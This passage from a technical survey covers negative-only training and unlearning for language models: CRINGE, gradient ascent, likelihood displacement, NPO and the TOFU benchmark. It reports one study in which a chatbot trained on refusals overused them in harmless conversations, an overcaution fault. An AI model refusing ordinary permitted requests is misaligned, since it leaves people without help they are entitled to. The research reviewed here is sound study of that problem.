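| right | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| 1,000 others | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Unlikelihood directly raises the scores of all other tokens, while CRINGE raises the score of only one. In this example, the irrelevant tokens barely gain even under unlikelihood. CRINGE's advantage in avoiding such gains should be larger when the model spreads its probability over many poor candidates, since CRINGE can directly raise only a token in the top k.

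Neither loss accounts for the fact that "awful" is also an insult. CRINGE makes it the most likely token in 60% of cases, and the next draw would then pick it 73% of the time. Adolphs and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes a model good enough to produce reasonable alternatives. Duan and colleagues later relied on a similar assumption when they used the model's own complete responses as anchors.

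In the iterative variant, the model finishes training and answers the training prompts again, and a classifier labels the new answers as good or bad. The labeled answers are added to the dataset for another round of training. The penalty then targets faults the model still has, which a fixed dataset may not contain, and the answers the classifier accepts become positive examples.

### Results on three dialogue tasks

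Adolphs and colleagues tested the loss on dialogue models with 400 million and 2.7 billion parameters. In the safety task, the models had to answer toxic Wikipedia comments without being toxic. The negative examples came from existing collections of toxic comments and unsafe dialogue, which also supplied positive ones. The contradiction task used dialogue replies labeled by people as contradictory or not, along with Reddit and other conversations. The open-domain task used about 22,000 conversations whose users had rated each chatbot reply as good or bad.

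The baselines included unlikelihood training, a reranker, and DIRECTOR. The reranker is a separate classifier that picks the best of several candidate replies. DIRECTOR gives the network a second output that rates each possible token and steers the choice of words during generation.

| Method | Safe replies | Replies without contradiction | F1, open-domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 59.4% | 79.3% | 14.9 |
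| Reranker | 74.6% | 87.0% | 16.0 |
| Unlikelihood | 86.7% | 92.3% | 17.5 |
| DIRECTOR | 95.2% | 94.7% | 16.8 |
| CRINGE, one round | 94.5% | 95.3% | 17.8 |
| CRINGE, iterated | 99.9% | 96.5% | 17.8 |

CRINGE beat unlikelihood by a clear margin on safety, a smaller one on contradictions, and barely at all on open-domain dialogue. On conversation topics absent from the training data, the iterated version of CRINGE scored 17.8, below unlikelihood's 18.5. Adolphs and colleagues suggest overfitting as a possible reason.

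The 99.9% safety score came from the same classifier that had labeled the model's replies for the second round, so it isn't an independent measure. Perspective API, an outside toxicity detector, largely confirms the result, with scores of 99.9% for iterated CRINGE, 97.5% for one round of CRINGE, 93.8% for unlikelihood and 100% for DIRECTOR. Safe replies weren't always sensible. The CRINGE model responded to one obscene message by expressing sympathy, asking about pets and mentioning that it had a cat.

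The comparison with unlikelihood is fairly informative because both methods used positive and negative examples. The comparison with the starting model is less informative about negative examples because the experiments include no model fine-tuned on the positive examples alone.

### Tests on larger models

Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) make that missing comparison in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, a study of public feedback on BlenderBot 3, Meta's 175-billion-parameter chatbot. They trained a reward model to label the chatbot's past replies as good or bad, then compared ways of using those labels to train a 3-billion-parameter version. Likelihood training on the good replies alone raised the share of new replies that the reward model labeled good from 83.3% to 90.3%. Adding the bad replies through CRINGE raised that share only to 90.4%, but it improved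 F1 more, from 16.6 to 17.5. A second round, with newly generated and labeled replies, raised the share to 94.5%.

Negative examples were less effective in a safety experiment in the same study. Adding unsafe replies as further negatives raised the share of safe replies in the most adversarial conversations only from 59.8% to 64.8%, and approval by the reward model fell from 90.4% to 71.3%. Training the model to answer those prompts with a polite refusal to discuss the subject raised the share of safe replies to 99.4%, but the model overused refusals in harmless conversations, even though their wording varied with the topic. Negative examples worked well for limiting this behavior, which positive examples had taught. When the researchers trained the model using CRINGE with refusals in harmless conversations as negative examples, approval returned to 90.4% and 99.6% of replies were safe.

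The study also found that the bad examples users supply for free are often unreliable. Crowdworkers rated as good 46% of the replies that users had flagged as inappropriate and 53% of those flagged as nonsensical. CRINGE training reached 85.1% approval when it used the users' thumbs up and down directly, and 90.4% when it used labels from a reward model trained partly on crowdworkers' labels.

The final system, BlenderBot 3x, gave good responses 94.4% of the time, compared with 85.3% for BlenderBot 3. The CRINGE loss therefore remained usable in a very large model, but the two systems were also trained on different data, so we can't attribute the improvement to the loss alone.

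*Some things are more CRINGE than others* (Xu, Lee and colleagues, 2023), a second paper from the same group, tested the original CRINGE loss on Llama 7B, a general language model with 7 billion parameters. The training data contained pairs of answers to the same instruction, and the loss treated the preferred answer as good and the other as bad. An automatic judge compared each model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model. After two rounds, CRINGE won 47.7% of comparisons, up from 36.7% for the model before this training. Proximal policy optimization, the algorithm commonly used in RLHF, won 48.5%, and DPO won 50.2%.

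The paper's own proposal, Pairwise CRINGE, multiplies the combined loss on both answers by

σ((b − M)/τ), where M = log p(preferred answer) − log p(other answer)

The settings b and τ determine when and how sharply the loss switches off. The factor shrinks once the model clearly favors the preferred answer, much like the weight in DPO. Pairwise CRINGE's 54.7% win rate came after two rounds of training, while the DPO figure is for one. With equal rounds, its lead over DPO is smaller, at 52.0% to 50.2% after one round and 54.7% to 53.6% after two.

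On Llama, CRINGE worked best with α between 0.005 and 0.01, whereas Adolphs and colleagues had used values of 0.5 and above. The negative term therefore had very little weight relative to likelihood training on the preferred answers, and there was no run without it to measure its contribution. The tests on Llama and the smaller BlenderBot also did not include unlikelihood training, so they do not confirm the advantage CRINGE had over that method on the original tasks.

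### Specifying where the probability should go

Every experiment so far also trained on good text, but Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi (2024), in *Towards Minimal Targeted Updates of Language Models with Targeted Negative Training*, argue that this still doesn't determine what should replace an unwanted token. Using annotators' labels for individual tokens in a model's output, they applied either GA or unlikelihood to the bad tokens and likelihood training to the rest. The training data didn't include a correct token for the positions where the model had gone wrong. On their two datasets, GA made word repetitions 17 and 38 times as frequent as in the original model, and unlikelihood caused a stray "??" to appear in 1.1% and 5.4% of outputs.

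Their alternative, targeted negative training, defines the whole distribution the model should learn. At a position with a bad token, the target is the original model's distribution with that token removed and the rest rescaled, as in the earlier example with Sydney removed. At all other positions, the target is the original distribution. Training minimizes the KL divergence between the target and the current model at each position. The method needs only the original model and labels on its bad tokens, so it fits the strict negative-only setting, with the original model's predictions as the anchor. Zhang and colleagues report a better trade-off between removing unwanted behavior and preserving the rest than with the older losses.

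In the example of the insulted chatbot, the target gives "awful" 0.50, "right" 0.33 and the other tokens 0.17 between them. "Right" keeps a substantial probability, but "awful" is still the most likely reply. A later label can remove "awful" too, and the order of the labels doesn't affect the final target. The drawback is that somebody has to flag each bad token, because the method preserves every token that nobody has flagged.

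## How lowering likelihood fails

Targeted negative training needs a label on every bad token, but most negative feedback applies to a whole response. The most direct way to use such feedback is gradient ascent (GA) on the whole response. He and Glass did this in 2019 but followed each negative update with training on ordinary dialogue. Later researchers tried GA with less of this kind of supporting training, first to remove memorized text and then to remove harmful behavior.

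### Gradient ascent on memorized text

Language models can recite passages from their training data, including phone numbers and home addresses, and retraining a model after every deletion request would be too expensive. Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, proposed applying gradient ascent (GA) to the passages the model should forget. They used no retained text and no penalty for diverging from the reference model, so their method belongs to the strict negative-only setting.

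Jang and colleagues' only safeguard was a rule for when to stop training. They measured how often the model's top prediction matched the next token of a passage, and how much of the passage the model reproduced when given its opening. They stopped once both averages fell below the model's averages on text it had never seen. For their largest model, this meant a match rate of 34% or less.

The experiments used three sizes of GPT-Neo, an open language model, and groups of 32 passages of 200 tokens each. Every update used the whole group, so the largest model needed only about 11 updates and the smallest about 17.

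| Parameters | Top prediction matches passage | Accuracy, nine tasks | Dialogue F1 | Perplexity, Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 77% → 27% | 43.4% → 39.9% | 9.4 → 2.6 | 38 → 1,986 |
| 1.3 billion | 92% → 30% | 49.8% → 49.7% | 11.5 → 8.5 | 19 → 27 |
| 2.7 billion | 93% → 31% | 52.3% → 51.9% | 11.5 → 11.1 | 16 → 21 |

Jang and colleagues conclude that GA does little or no harm to larger models. That fits their accuracy figures, but perplexity rose by about 30% even in the largest model. Accuracy can be misleading. The smallest model lost only 3.5 percentage points on the nine tasks, most of them multiple-choice, while its perplexity rose more than fiftyfold. Its accuracy was already near chance on several of those tasks, so it had little room to fall.

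Removing more passages at once damaged the larger models too. With 128 passages, the average accuracy of the 2.7-billion-parameter model fell to between 34.8% and 50.2%, depending on the passages. In the worst case, it correctly predicted the last word of a story passage 0.4% of the time, down from 62%. Removing the same 128 passages in four successive groups of 32 caused almost no loss of accuracy. Jang and colleagues don't explain this difference, but they found that later groups took only one or two passes to remove, perhaps because the passages resembled one another.

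The damage also depended on the kind of text. Ten updates on eight passages lowered the 1.3-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 0.4 points when the passages were company emails and by 4.5 points when they were patent descriptions. Jang and colleagues observe that updates on structured text, such as address lists and code, tend to do less damage than updates on ordinary English prose.

### Gradient ascent on harmful responses

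Yao and colleagues targeted harmful replies in general, rather than memorized passages. They wanted to stop such replies to new prompts as well, and the model need not have seen the harmful examples before. They argued that gradient ascent, which has a reputation for being crude, would suit language models because such large networks can tolerate it.

Their first experiment with plain GA used the 1.3-billion-parameter model OPT-1.3B. After about 200 batches, the loss on the harmful replies had passed 60, which corresponds to a likelihood of about 10⁻²⁶. The model still gave harmful answers, because training had made the recorded replies extremely unlikely without ruling out other harmful ones. After about 1,000 batches, the harmful answers stopped, and the model responded to harmful prompts with blank space or strings of nonsense. It also failed on normal questions. When asked which language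 all people in Europe speak, it repeated the heading "Answer".

Yao and colleagues then added two terms to the loss:

L = ε₁ · log π(harmful reply) − ε₂ · log π(random reply) + ε₃ · KL(reference‖current)

The first term in the loss is gradient ascent (GA). The second trains the model to answer a harmful prompt with an unrelated reply from the normal dataset, so that it still learns from grammatical text. The third is a KL penalty, computed on normal prompts and replies, that keeps the model's predictions close to those of the original. This penalty preserved performance better than ordinary likelihood training on the normal data. The weights ε₁, ε₂ and ε₃ set the relative strength of the three terms.

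The normal data also needed to have the same format as the harmful data. If the harmful data contained questions and the normal data contained book text, the model could learn to produce nonsense whenever it saw a question. Matching the format doesn't fully remove this shortcut. In another experiment, on false answers, Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the misleading questions in the forget set differ from the straightforward ones in the normal set, and that the model can use the difference to decide when to answer.

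The results below are for OPT-1.3B on 200 harmful prompts it had not seen in training. A higher reward, from a separate reward model, means better answers to normal questions.

| Training | Harmful replies | Share of distinct tokens in replies | Reward on normal questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 0.80 | −3.60 |
| GA and KL penalty | 3% | 0.10 | −3.84 |
| GA, KL penalty and random replies | 7% | 0.82 | −2.98 |
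| GA, KL penalty and a fixed refusal | 3% | 0.82 | −3.26 |
| RLHF | 7.5% | 0.88 | −3.21 |

The paper labels the second row "GA", but the listed settings include the KL penalty. That version beat RLHF most clearly on harmful replies, but its output was mostly a single repeated character. The version with random replies kept its output varied but gave only one fewer harmful reply in 200 than RLHF. The version with a fixed refusal, "I can't assist it", did well on both harmlessness and variety, but it gives the model a reply to learn, which goes beyond negative-only feedback.

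Random replies didn't reliably prevent repetition. On Llama 2 7B, the proportion of distinct tokens was 0.96 for GA with the KL penalty, but fell to 0.17 when random replies were added. The reward figures are also a narrow test of general ability, because the questions came from TruthfulQA, which had supplied the normal training data. The experiments show that GA with an anchor can suppress harmful replies while preserving performance on questions like those in the anchor, but they give little reason to think the harmful examples alone would have been enough.

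### Why gradient ascent does not stop

Ordinary likelihood training slows down by itself because its gradient on the correct token's logit, 1 − p, shrinks as p approaches one. Gradient ascent (GA) uses the same factor to lower an unwanted token's logit, so its gradient is largest when the token's probability is already near zero. GA minimizes log p, which has no lower bound, so training never reaches a minimum.

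Pushing an impossible token further down can do harm because it also changes other outputs. A small softmax classifier with two prompts shows why. The classifier represents each prompt as a unit vector and gives each token a weight vector. A token's logit is the inner product of the two, and training adjusts only the weight vectors. A training step on one prompt therefore changes each token's logit on the other prompt by its change on the first, multiplied by the inner product of the two prompt vectors.

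Take the earlier prompt "The capital of Australia is", with the same four probabilities as before, and a second prompt, "The Harbour Bridge is in". For the second, the classifier correctly gives Sydney 0.90, with 0.06 for Melbourne and 0.02 each for Canberra and Perth. Let the inner product of the prompts' vectors be 0.1, so that they are only slightly similar. GA against Sydney on the first prompt, with a step size of 1, has these effects:

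| GA steps | Loss on Sydney, first prompt | Fall in Sydney's logit at the next step | Sydney, second prompt | Melbourne, second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 6.5 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 16.3 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.24 |
| 20 | 36.3 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| 50 | 96.3 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.99 |

By the fifth step, Sydney's probability on the first prompt is below 0.2%, so lowering it further is of little use, but training continues at full strength. Each further step lowers Sydney's logit by one, raises Melbourne's by almost one, and changes both logits on the second prompt by a tenth as much. By the twentieth step, the classifier wrongly places the Harbour Bridge in Melbourne. The unlikelihood loss pushes less as Sydney's probability falls, so fifty steps of it would leave Sydney's probability on the second prompt at about 0.85.

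A language model has many thousands of tokens and an enormous number of overlapping contexts, so the same process can damage nearly all of them, which is called catastrophic collapse. This may be why Jang and colleagues depended on stopping early. Their stopping rule used averages over a group of passages, so gradient ascent kept lowering the likelihood of passages the model had already forgotten until it had forgotten the rest. Unlearning prose may have done more damage than unlearning address lists because prose has more in common with other text, although they didn't test this explanation. The 2024 work on negative preference optimization gives a formal proof of the divergence.

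Adding retained data limits the damage only if GA has a small enough weight. Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026), in *Loss is Not Behavior*, prove this for linear regression, where a model predicts a number and its loss is the squared error. Training minimizes the loss on the retained examples minus ρ times the loss on the forgotten ones. With one forgotten example among n, the result differs from a model retrained without that example. The difference in the prediction for any other input a is

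(ρ/n) · kₐ · e / (1 − ρk/n)

Here e is the retrained model's error on the forgotten example, k measures how distinctive that example is given the retained data, and kₐ measures how strongly changes aimed at the example carry over to input a. The denominator doubles the difference when ρk/n is 0.5 and multiplies it by ten at 0.9. At 1 or above, the objective has no stable minimum. These thresholds don't apply directly to language models, because under squared error the push grows with the error instead of leveling off. But the formula separates the strength of the push from its transfer to other inputs, which a single measure of forgetting would combine.

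Zhao and colleagues also trained small networks to forget one class of handwritten digits. Several methods reached the same loss on the forgotten digits as a retrained network, but their predictions for those digits differed widely. This is consistent with the OPT-1.3B result, in which harmful answers persisted at a loss of 60. A high loss shows only that the model is unlikely to produce the recorded response.

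### Displacement between similar responses

A loss that stops pushing likelihood down prevents the runaway in the table, but it doesn't determine where the removed probability goes. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem in DPO. It uses "likelihood displacement" for cases where the preferred response becomes less likely even though training widens the gap between it and the dispreferred one. The displacement is benign if probability moves to equally good responses and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

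Displacement occurred even when a model was trained on a single prompt with one-token answers. Each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement. In OLMo-1B, a small open model, training to prefer "No" over "Never" cut the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs. "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose most. In Llama-3-8B, training to prefer "Yes" over "No" cut the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but the probability went mainly to other spellings of "yes".

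To explain this, Razin and colleagues analyze how the model computes its logits. It turns the prompt and the preceding tokens into a vector, the hidden embedding, and compares it with an output vector for each token in the vocabulary. They simplify the network by treating hidden embeddings as quantities that training can adjust directly. Write h(y,k) for the embedding from which the model predicts the kth token of response y, and let y⁺ and y⁻ be the preferred and dispreferred responses. Up to a positive factor, y⁻ then contributes the following term to the rate at which log π(y⁺) changes:

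− Σₖ Σⱼ αₖⱼ · ⟨h(y⁺,k), h(y⁻,j)⟩

The angle brackets denote an inner product, which is large when two vectors point the same way. Each coefficient α compares the model's prediction errors at the two positions. An error here is the one-hot vector of the actual token minus the predicted probabilities. Razin and colleagues found that the coefficients were mostly positive in the models and datasets they checked. So the more similar the embeddings of the two responses are, the more the penalty on y⁻ lowers the likelihood of y⁺. The first tokens add another such term, which depends on how similar their output vectors are.

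Setting all the coefficients to one gives a similarity measure, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

CHES = ⟨Σₖ h(y⁺,k), Σⱼ h(y⁻,j)⟩ − ‖Σₖ h(y⁺,k)‖²

The first part comes from the penalty on y⁻ and the second from the reward on y⁺. To test the score, Razin and colleagues used it to rank the pairs in a preference dataset, then trained models on groups of 512 from different points in the ranking. Training on groups with higher scores always produced more displacement, while training on those with the lowest scores made the preferred responses more likely. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other didn't predict displacement.

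One experiment used DPO to train two chat models to refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two replies to every prompt, and an automatic judge labeled each reply as a refusal or a non-refusal. Refusals were preferred over non-refusals, and a reward model chose between replies of the same kind. After training, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. It fell by similar amounts on new prompts.

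The drop occurred because the models already refused most of the requests, so for over 70% of prompts both replies in the pair were refusals, and training penalized one of them. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop and raised the refusal rate. Adding a likelihood term on the preferred replies also prevented the drop but raised the rate less. Training on a separate set of more varied, human-labeled replies caused no displacement.

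### The same argument without a preferred response

All of these experiments used pairs, and negative-only data have no y⁺ to displace. The mechanism still applies, because the equation of Razin and colleagues for any third response adds up separate contributions from y⁺ and y⁻. Removing y⁺ leaves the push from y⁻. Under GA on y⁻ alone, the log-likelihood of another response v with a different first token changes at the rate

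− ⟨W(v₁) − W̄, W(y₁⁻) − W̄⟩ − Σₖ Σⱼ βₖⱼ · ⟨h(v,k), h(y⁻,j)⟩

where W(v₁) and W(y₁⁻) are the output vectors of the first tokens, W̄ is the average output vector weighted by the model's probabilities, and the coefficients β compare prediction errors as α did. The part of the sum with k = j = 1 is the softmax effect from the first Sydney example, which favors the likeliest alternatives. The rest depends on what the model represents as similar.

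These two influences can conflict. Suppose a model can answer "No", "Never" or "Yes", whose output vectors are (1, 0.3), (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The prompt's embedding is (−0.20, 3.05), which gives probabilities of 0.50, 0.20 and 0.30. The only label marks "Never" as bad. The table compares a step of size 1 on the logits with a step of size 1 on the prompt's embedding, where the output vectors stay fixed.

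| Answer | Start | Logits adjusted directly | Embedding adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| Never (marked bad) | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Yes | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.58 |

When the step acts on the logits, "No" gains the most probability because it was the most likely alternative. When the step acts on the embedding, moving away from "Never" also moves it away from "No", so "Yes" becomes the most likely answer. Training a real network adjusts both embeddings and output vectors, so either effect can dominate. Still, the example shows that displacement to an opposite answer can happen without a preference pair.

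Negative-only training is more exposed than DPO to the squeezing effect, which concentrates probability on the most likely other token. Ren and Sutherland suspected that this effect caused displacement in DPO, but Razin and colleagues prove that it can't be the whole cause. In the simplified model that Ren and Sutherland analyzed, where the embeddings are fixed, the upward push on the preferred response always outweighs the squeezing, so that response never becomes less likely. Negative-only training has no preferred response, so it lacks this upward push, and the squeezing adds to whatever effect the embeddings have.

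The refusal experiment carries over less well because it penalized refusals, whereas training on a dataset of harmful replies would not. A closer parallel would be a negative label on a mostly good response, such as a solution with one wrong step or a polite refusal with a factual error. Razin and colleagues also caution that the signs of the coefficients β are hard to predict for arbitrary responses, so the theory gives no general way to tell which ones will become more likely.

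Filtering by CHES score is also harder with negative-only data, because the score compares a bad response with a good one and these data contain no good ones. The model's own earlier answers could replace the good responses, but the filter would then protect those answers whether or not they were good.

### Later explanations of displacement

Most work from 2025 and 2026 uses preference pairs. According to earlier theory cited in *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025), DPO tends to lower the likelihood of dispreferred responses more than it raises the likelihood of preferred ones. To that extent, DPO behaves like training on negatives even when good examples are available.

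Updates can also interfere across prompts. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports experiments in which updates on one pair also raised the likelihood of other responses with related meanings. When the training set contained many pairs, each pair's updates affected related responses in the others. The paper calls this semantic spillover and proposes it as a possible cause of displacement. Razin and colleagues similarly show that training on other prompts can lower the likelihood of a preferred response, even when those prompts have different answers.

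The tokens in a response can lose likelihood very unevenly. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes a significant part of displacement to a few outlier tokens whose probability drops sharply, and reduces displacement with a regularization term aimed at such tokens. Under both GA and DPO, driving one token's probability close to zero is enough to make the whole response improbable.

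Another approach changes the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Many such penalties, including KL divergence, apply a function f to the ratio t between a response's new and old probabilities and average the result under the reference model. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) shows that f must have its minimum at a ratio of 1 or more for the penalty to counter the fall in both responses' probabilities. The usual form of the KL penalty, f(t) = t log t, doesn't meet this condition because its minimum is at about 0.37. SquaredPO, a new loss that meets the condition, reduced displacement in tests and performed about as well as DPO on standard benchmarks. The condition is necessary but not proven sufficient, the theory covers only the final optimum, and the main experiments used one model and one dataset.

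How much this matters depends on the task. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists several studies in which DPO made models worse at mathematics and reasoning. Few responses to such problems are correct, so displaced probability will usually go to a wrong one. For open-ended requests with many acceptable answers, the same displacement may do no harm.

### Penalized text that a model learns

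Lowering the likelihood of a text also gives the model information about it, because a network has to store something that identifies a particular string to assign it an extremely low probability. Someone who can see the logits could look for tokens with unusually low scores, and the model might use the information in another context. *LLMs Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text* (Roger, 2023) tested whether a model would use it this way, with Pythia-160M, an open model with 160 million parameters.

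The task was to produce passwords made of 16 tokens, each drawn from an alphabet of 26. Roger created 2,560 passwords to penalize and trained the model in three phases:

1. The model learned to write random passwords after the word "regular", until it did as well as possible without memorizing any.
2. DPO trained it to prefer random passwords over the penalized ones after the same word. Each penalized password appeared 60 times.
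3. The model learned to write 95% of the penalized passwords after a different word, "reverse", while the training from the earlier phases continued.

The remaining 5% of penalized passwords never appeared as something to write. In the third phase, the model gave them a likelihood 13% above chance on average over eight runs, a small but statistically significant difference. It should have done no better than chance if it had learned nothing usable about them. Random passwords, used as a control, stayed slightly below chance.

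The experiment shows that penalized text can leak into a model's output, but under conditions that strongly favor leakage. The third phase explicitly taught the model that "reverse" calls for penalized passwords, so the model only had to extend that rule to the held-out ones. Roger also had to freeze half of the network's layers during the second phase, although the post is inconsistent about which half. The effect appeared only in some models and only when the held-out passwords made up less than 25% of the penalized ones. It was also temporary, and the 13% figure comes from the point in the third phase when the held-out passwords were most likely.

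The training used pairs, not negatives alone, so it doesn't show that GA or an unlikelihood loss would have the same effect. No one could have recovered a password this way either. The measure averages over tokens, so a 13% gain raises the probability of each correct token from about 3.8% to 4.3%, and recovering a password takes 16 correct tokens in a row. The narrower, practical concern is that a model penalized for revealing a secret or exploiting a particular software bug may learn new details about it from the training examples.

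## Negative preference optimization

In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) proposed a loss whose gradient shrinks as the unwanted response becomes unlikely, to avoid the catastrophic collapse that gradient ascent (GA) can cause. (This is not the group that proposed targeted negative training.) They designed the method for unlearning, so their negative examples were training data that a model should forget rather than harmful replies.

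### Deriving the loss from DPO

Negative preference optimization (NPO) starts from the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO) and treats each item in the forget set as the dispreferred half of a pair whose preferred half is missing. Write r for the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), the likelihood of a response under the current model divided by its likelihood under the reference model. Without the preferred response, the DPO loss reduces to log(1 + r^β), the expression from the first section. Zhang and colleagues multiply this by a constant:

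L = (2/β) · log(1 + r^β), averaged over the forget set

Deleting the preferred response has the same effect as fixing its ratio at 1. NPO therefore treats every bad response as if it were paired with a good one whose likelihood never changes, but the loss doesn't specify what that good response is.

Unlike the GA loss, the NPO loss is bounded below. Since r^β is always positive, the loss stays above zero and approaches zero as r shrinks. With β = 0.1, it starts at 20 · log 2, or about 13.9, so it can never fall by more than that.

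The two losses are closely related. When β is small, r^β = exp(β log r) is approximately 1 + β log r. Subtracting the starting value of the loss, (2/β) log 2, gives

(2/β) · log((1 + r^β)/2) ≈ (2/β) · log(1 + (β/2) log r) ≈ log r

Both approximations become exact as β goes to 0. The result, log r, is the GA loss, log π(y|x), minus a constant. GA is therefore the limiting case of NPO, and β determines how soon the two diverge.

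### How the push fades

Differentiating the NPO loss with respect to log r gives the weight

W = 2r^β / (1 + r^β)

which multiplies the GA gradient. The constant 2/β makes W equal to 1 when r = 1. At the start of training, the current model and the reference model are identical, so the first NPO step is exactly a GA step. The weight then depends on β and on how far the response's log-likelihood has fallen:

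| log r | W, β = 0.01 | W, β = 0.1 | W, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | 0.995 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| −10 | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.00009 |
| −50 | 0.76 | 0.013 | practically 0 |

These falls are less extreme than they look, because log r adds up the changes for every token in the response. In a 50-token response, a typical token keeps about 82% of its original probability at log r = −10 and about 37% at log r = −50. With β = 0.1, NPO has almost stopped lowering the response's probability by the second point. If updates on other examples make a bad response more likely than it was under the reference model, W rises above 1, up to a maximum of 2.

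The unlikelihood loss also weakens as a token becomes less likely, so it has little effect on a token that was rare from the start, whereas NPO starts at full strength however rare the response is.

The weight also does not change where the probability goes. In the earlier example about the capital of Australia, five NPO steps against Sydney with β = 0.1 leave Melbourne at 0.91 and Canberra at 0.07, compared with 0.93 and 0.06 for GA. The reference model does not prevent this shift either, because NPO, like DPO, evaluates it only on the responses in the training data.

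### Slower divergence

The two-prompt classifier from the previous section shows the effect of the fading weight. The table gives the probability of "Sydney" on the second prompt, "The Harbour Bridge is in", while training lowers its probability on the first prompt with a step size of 1.

| Steps | GA | NPO, β = 0.1 | NPO, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.85 |
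| 50 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.84 |
| 500 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.81 |

NPO does far less damage than GA in the same number of steps, but the damage continues. With β = 0.1, the classifier wrongly assigns the Harbour Bridge to Melbourne by step 50. A single-token answer is a hard case for this value of β because only one token contributes to the fall in log r.

Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this result for logistic regression, in which a model chooses between two labels and gives label 1 the probability σ(⟨x,θ⟩) for an input x and parameters θ. The theorem makes these assumptions:

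- The n inputs in the forget set are linearly independent, which requires at least as many parameters as inputs.
- The inputs and the starting parameters have bounded size, and no input is close to zero.
- The inputs are nearly orthogonal: the inner product of any two is at most a constant divided by n.
- Training uses gradient descent with step size η, which is at most 1 for NPO.

The theorem measures how far the model has moved by the change in its logits on the forget set (the square root of the sum of their squared changes). After t steps, up to constant factors, this distance is

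- ηt/√n for GA
- √n · log(1 + c·ηt/n) for NPO, where c is a constant

GA diverges linearly and NPO logarithmically. The proof relies on near-orthogonality to treat each example almost separately. Let b be the distance that one example's logit has moved. A GA step adds to b an amount proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability of the unwanted label, and this amount only grows as p falls. An NPO step multiplies that amount by W, which shrinks roughly in proportion to exp(−βb). If b grows at the rate k·exp(−βb), then b = (1/β) · log(1 + βkt) at time t.

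A logarithm has no upper limit, so NPO slows the divergence without stopping it. Each tenfold increase in the number of steps adds roughly the same distance, (1/β) · log 10, which is 23 when β = 0.1. The classifier shows a similar change, with log r for Sydney on the first prompt falling from about −29 after 50 steps to about −53 after 500. The loss is bounded, but it reaches its lower bound only when the likelihood is exactly zero, so a further step can always reduce it.

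The theorem leaves out much of what makes unlearning difficult. It measures movement only on the forget set, while the harm occurs on other inputs. Near-orthogonality also describes real forget sets poorly, since they may contain twenty questions about the same person. The theorem covers only two labels, so probability removed from one must move to the other. It also assumes plain gradient descent, whereas the language-model experiments used AdamW, which divides each update by the recent size of the gradients and so partly offsets a fading weight.

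Zhang and colleagues also ran a small simulation with 200 examples to forget and 1,000 to keep, comparing each model with one trained only on the examples to keep. Both GA and NPO came very close to that model on the forgotten examples within 1,200 steps. On the kept examples, GA then kept moving away from it, even with a retain loss, which is ordinary likelihood training on the data to keep. With a retain loss, NPO drifted slowly and leveled off, as did DPO using random labels as the preferred answers.

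### The TOFU benchmark

Zhang and colleagues ran their main experiments on the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, a benchmark that Maini, Feng and colleagues had introduced a few months earlier in *TOFU* (2024). *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) describes the benchmark as the de facto testbed for unlearning in language models.

TOFU consists of 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers about each. GPT-4 wrote the answers from assigned details such as birthplace, genre and parents' occupations. Because the authors don't exist, a model can learn about them only from this dataset. A model is first fine-tuned on all 4,000 questions, and the unlearning method must then make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors (1%, 5% or 10% of the data). A second model is fine-tuned only on the remaining authors, so it answers questions about the removed ones fluently but wrongly. This is how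 the first model would behave after perfect unlearning.

The test for forgetting starts with the truth ratio, which compares how likely the model finds wrong and right answers to a question:

truth ratio = (average of P(wrong answer)^(1/length) over five wrong answers) / P(reworded correct answer)^(1/length)

For instance, one invented author, Carmen Montenegro, writes historical fiction. A wrong answer has the same form as the correct one but gives her genre as romance. The correct answer is reworded because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact sentence the model saw. A ratio well below 1 means the model still favors the truth, even if it no longer recites the original answer.

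Maini and colleagues compute this ratio for every question in the forget set, once with the unlearned model and once with the retrained one. They compare the two sets of ratios with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The test's p-value is the forget quality. A high value means the test detects no clear difference between the two models. Zhang and colleagues count anything above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting.

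This measure penalizes forgetting too much as well as too little. A model that has collapsed into gibberish reveals nothing about the authors, but its forget quality is close to zero because its truth ratios differ from those of the retrained model. However, the p-value depends on the number of questions. With the 1% forget set (2 authors, 40 questions), the distributions can differ by about 0.30 at their widest point and still pass the 0.05 threshold. With the 5% forget set (10 authors, 200 questions), the limit is about 0.14. Passing the test with the 1% set is therefore weaker evidence than passing it with the 5% set.

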